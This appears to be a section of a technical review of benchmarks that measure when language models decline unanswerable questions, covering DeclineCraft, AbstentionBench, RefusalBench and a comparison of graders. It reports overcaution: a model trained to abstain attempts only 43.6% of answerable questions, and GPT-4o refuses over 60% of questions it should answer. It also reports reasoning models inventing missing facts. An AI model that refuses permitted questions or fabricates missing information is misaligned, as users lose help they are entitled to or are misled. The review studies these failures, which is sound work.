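*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on 700 questions that an older copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft can answer, and 300 that it can't because they are about features added to the wiki later. Letting models run up to two more searches barely changed their average accuracy on the answerable questions, from 68.5% to 69.3%. On the unanswerable ones, models admitted not knowing in 46.4% of responses, down from 56.4%. A test with only answerable questions would have missed this drop and made the extra searches look slightly helpful.

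Testing only on unanswerable questions would be the opposite mistake, because it wouldn't show how often a model abstains on answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain, declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Few products face a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions like the one in these tests. About two-thirds of the questions in RefusalBench's single-document set call for a refusal. In do Rosario and colleagues' test of retrieval products, the documents lacked an answer for only 1.8% of the questions, though that figure comes from a single collection of public facts.

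Readers can adjust for this if a test reports the shares of right and wrong answers separately for each type of question. Let *s* be a type's share of the questions in the reader's own setting, *R* the share of that type answered correctly and *W* the share answered wrongly. The expected score is then the sum, over all types, of

*s* × (*R* − *L* × *W*).

The test should have separate scores for questions with missing evidence and questions with misleading evidence, because a system can handle the first type well and the second badly. It should also include the number of questions of each type, because when only 18 questions are unanswerable, a single one changes the rate by almost 6 percentage points. Even then, reweighting works only if the test's questions are about as hard as real ones of the same type.

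A combined score can't be adjusted this way. Definitions also differ between tests. For example, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a version of abstention recall that also penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions.

### AbstentionBench and its labels

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total. It covers questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. In one example of missing context, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg/kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the final question.

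One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and focused on abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models trained to reason had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from, even though the training made their answers more accurate. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

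These models are now old, and the newer results mostly come from smaller models that researchers trained themselves. Li and colleagues, who trained models to compare pieces of reasoning, report a recall of 50% to 53% for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so size still made little difference. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved when training rewarded efficient reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't have to make abstention worse. The models in that study did worse on subjective questions and questions with false premises than on the other types.

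Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model also had an abstention precision of 92.5%, meaning that 92.5% of its abstentions were correct. That figure depends partly on how many questions call for abstention. The published figures imply that 47% of the benchmark's questions do, and that the model declined about 4% of the answerable ones. If only 5% of a product's questions called for abstention, the same model's precision would be about 43%.

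Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Li and colleagues looked for questions on which four of their models made the same decision but the label disagreed. They found this in 32.6% of the questions in a set of moral dilemmas, 32.5% of those in MediQ and 0.9% of the altered grade-school mathematics problems. Their counts add up to about 11% across all datasets. The moral dilemmas are a convincing case of wrong labels, because the label requires abstention while the prompt pushes the model to choose.

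For MediQ, the figure is weaker evidence. All four models had the same kind of training, and earlier models almost never abstained on these questions. If the models share a weakness, they will agree with each other and contradict a correct label.

Labels can also become outdated. Kirichenko and colleagues label a question about recent events unanswerable if its answer has changed since the models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and a model with web search can look it up, so both could be penalized for answering correctly.

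The grader also adds error. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. *TIAR* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives the figure as 82.3%. If a grader mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, a true recall of *r* appears as 0.12 + 0.76*r*. A true 10-percentage-point difference in recall between two models would then appear as 7.6 points.

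### RefusalBench and refusing for the right reason

Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench by making flawed versions of questions that models could already answer. They started with 100 questions with a single passage each and 100 with several documents each. Language models then rewrote the questions or passages using 176 strategies to introduce ambiguities, contradictions, missing information, false premises, requests for the wrong level of detail and requests for opinions.

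Each defect has three levels of severity. A model should still answer when the defect is mild, and refuse when it is medium or severe. The researchers kept a rewritten example only if every checking model approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document set and 88.3% of one from the multi-document set.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the single-document set, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the right reason. A model that declines a contradictory question because "information is missing" therefore fails, even though it avoided giving the user a wrong answer. Models often made this mistake, so refusal accuracy understates how often they refused when they should have.

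On the single-document set, GPT-4o, for example, missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but it identified the right reason for refusing just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78. We would expect this if models differ mainly in how cautious they are, rather than in how well they recognise defects.

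RefusalBench's prompt, which restricts models to the supplied documents, may explain some of GPT-4o's unnecessary refusals. When Thakur and colleagues tried the prompt on their Minecraft questions, it made models decline many answerable ones.

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial defects may not resemble the messier problems in real documents. The original questions were also unusually easy, because they picked ones that leading models already answered correctly. The test isolates the effect of a particular defect well, but it provides little evidence of how often a product will give wrong answers in normal use.

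### Hedges, partial answers and denied premises

Suppose the only document gives 1998 as the basketball player's birth year, and the system answers, "Probably 1998, but I'm not certain." Under AbstentionBench's definition, the caveat could make this an abstention, which earns 0 points. A grader that looks for an answer would mark it wrong, which loses 3 points at *L* = 3. NewsGuard's rule for false news claims supports the second reading, because it counts a repeated claim as misinformation even with a warning.

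Graders also have to classify responses that don't mention uncertainty. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of wording that can signal abstention, including rejecting the question's premise and presenting several views without choosing one. A system that gives both sides of a real dispute may therefore count as abstaining, even though it has given the user everything the sources contain.

Thakur and colleagues put denied premises in a separate category. One of their questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the item was added to the wiki after the system's documents were collected. Qwen3 32B answered that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would provide 0 points. Gemma 4 31B answered that its documents didn't mention the item and that answering would require knowing whether the item existed. Only Gemma's response would help a player who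 has just found the armor.

The researchers repeated their analysis, this time counting answers that denied the question's premise as abstentions. Their findings about retrieval stayed the same, but those about reasoning and release date changed. Under the strict rule, which doesn't count these denials as abstentions, turning on reasoning without retrieval significantly lowered abstention in 8 of 13 models. Much of that drop came from models that switched from admitting ignorance to denying that the item existed. Whether reasoning makes models less cautious therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator treats such denials as caution.

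Partial answers are hard even for people to grade. When three annotators scored 30 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.42. Agreement between the AI graders and the annotators was higher, at 0.66. It was easier to decide whether a response abstained, denied the question's premise or attempted an answer. The AI grader matched the majority of annotators on 96% of 70 such responses, and most disagreements involved a response that first abstained and then denied the premise.

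### Moon's comparison of graders

Moon tested how much the choice of grader affects conclusions about abstention. The main grader, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, judged the content of each reply. A rule-based grader checked each reply for a known correct answer and counted it as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know".

Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had judged them, and a separate copy of Claude labelled them too. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the main grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, a second AI grader 95.4% and the rule-based one 83.8%. The other 60 were replies on which the main and rule-based graders disagreed. On these, the main grader was right 86.7% of the time and the rule-based one 10.0%.

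The rule-based grader did badly partly because models often abstain without saying so at the start. According to the main grader, 12.7% of replies to the ordinary prompts declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. A rule that checks only the first sentence would miss more than a third of these abstentions. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% according to the main grader and 1% according to the rule-based grader.

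Switching graders changed the verdict on two of Moon's hypotheses:

- **Models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold.** The main grader supported this, with a difference of about 6 percentage points. Under the rule-based grader, the difference was about 3 points in the opposite direction.
- **Models withhold more correct answers than they would by following their own estimate of whether they know the answer.** The main grader didn't support this, but the rule-based one did. However, the rule-based grader found so few abstentions that Moon could test the hypothesis on only 4 of the 12 model versions.

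The main conclusions were the same with both graders. All 12 versions scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than they would have by never answering, and they barely responded to changes in the threshold. Moon recommends checking important comparisons with a second validated grader. The second AI grader agreed closely with the first, but Moon didn't use it to retest the two disputed hypotheses on every reply.

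Even a good grader can be too inaccurate for a close comparison, especially when the penalty is high. At *L* = 9, grading one hedged reply in 100 as wrong instead of as an abstention lowers the average score by 0.09 points. At that penalty, Moon's external threshold scored slightly higher than prompting models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Regrading about three of each model's 500 replies in the prompt's favor would have erased the difference. A grader that is right 97.1% of the time would misgrade about 15 of the 500.
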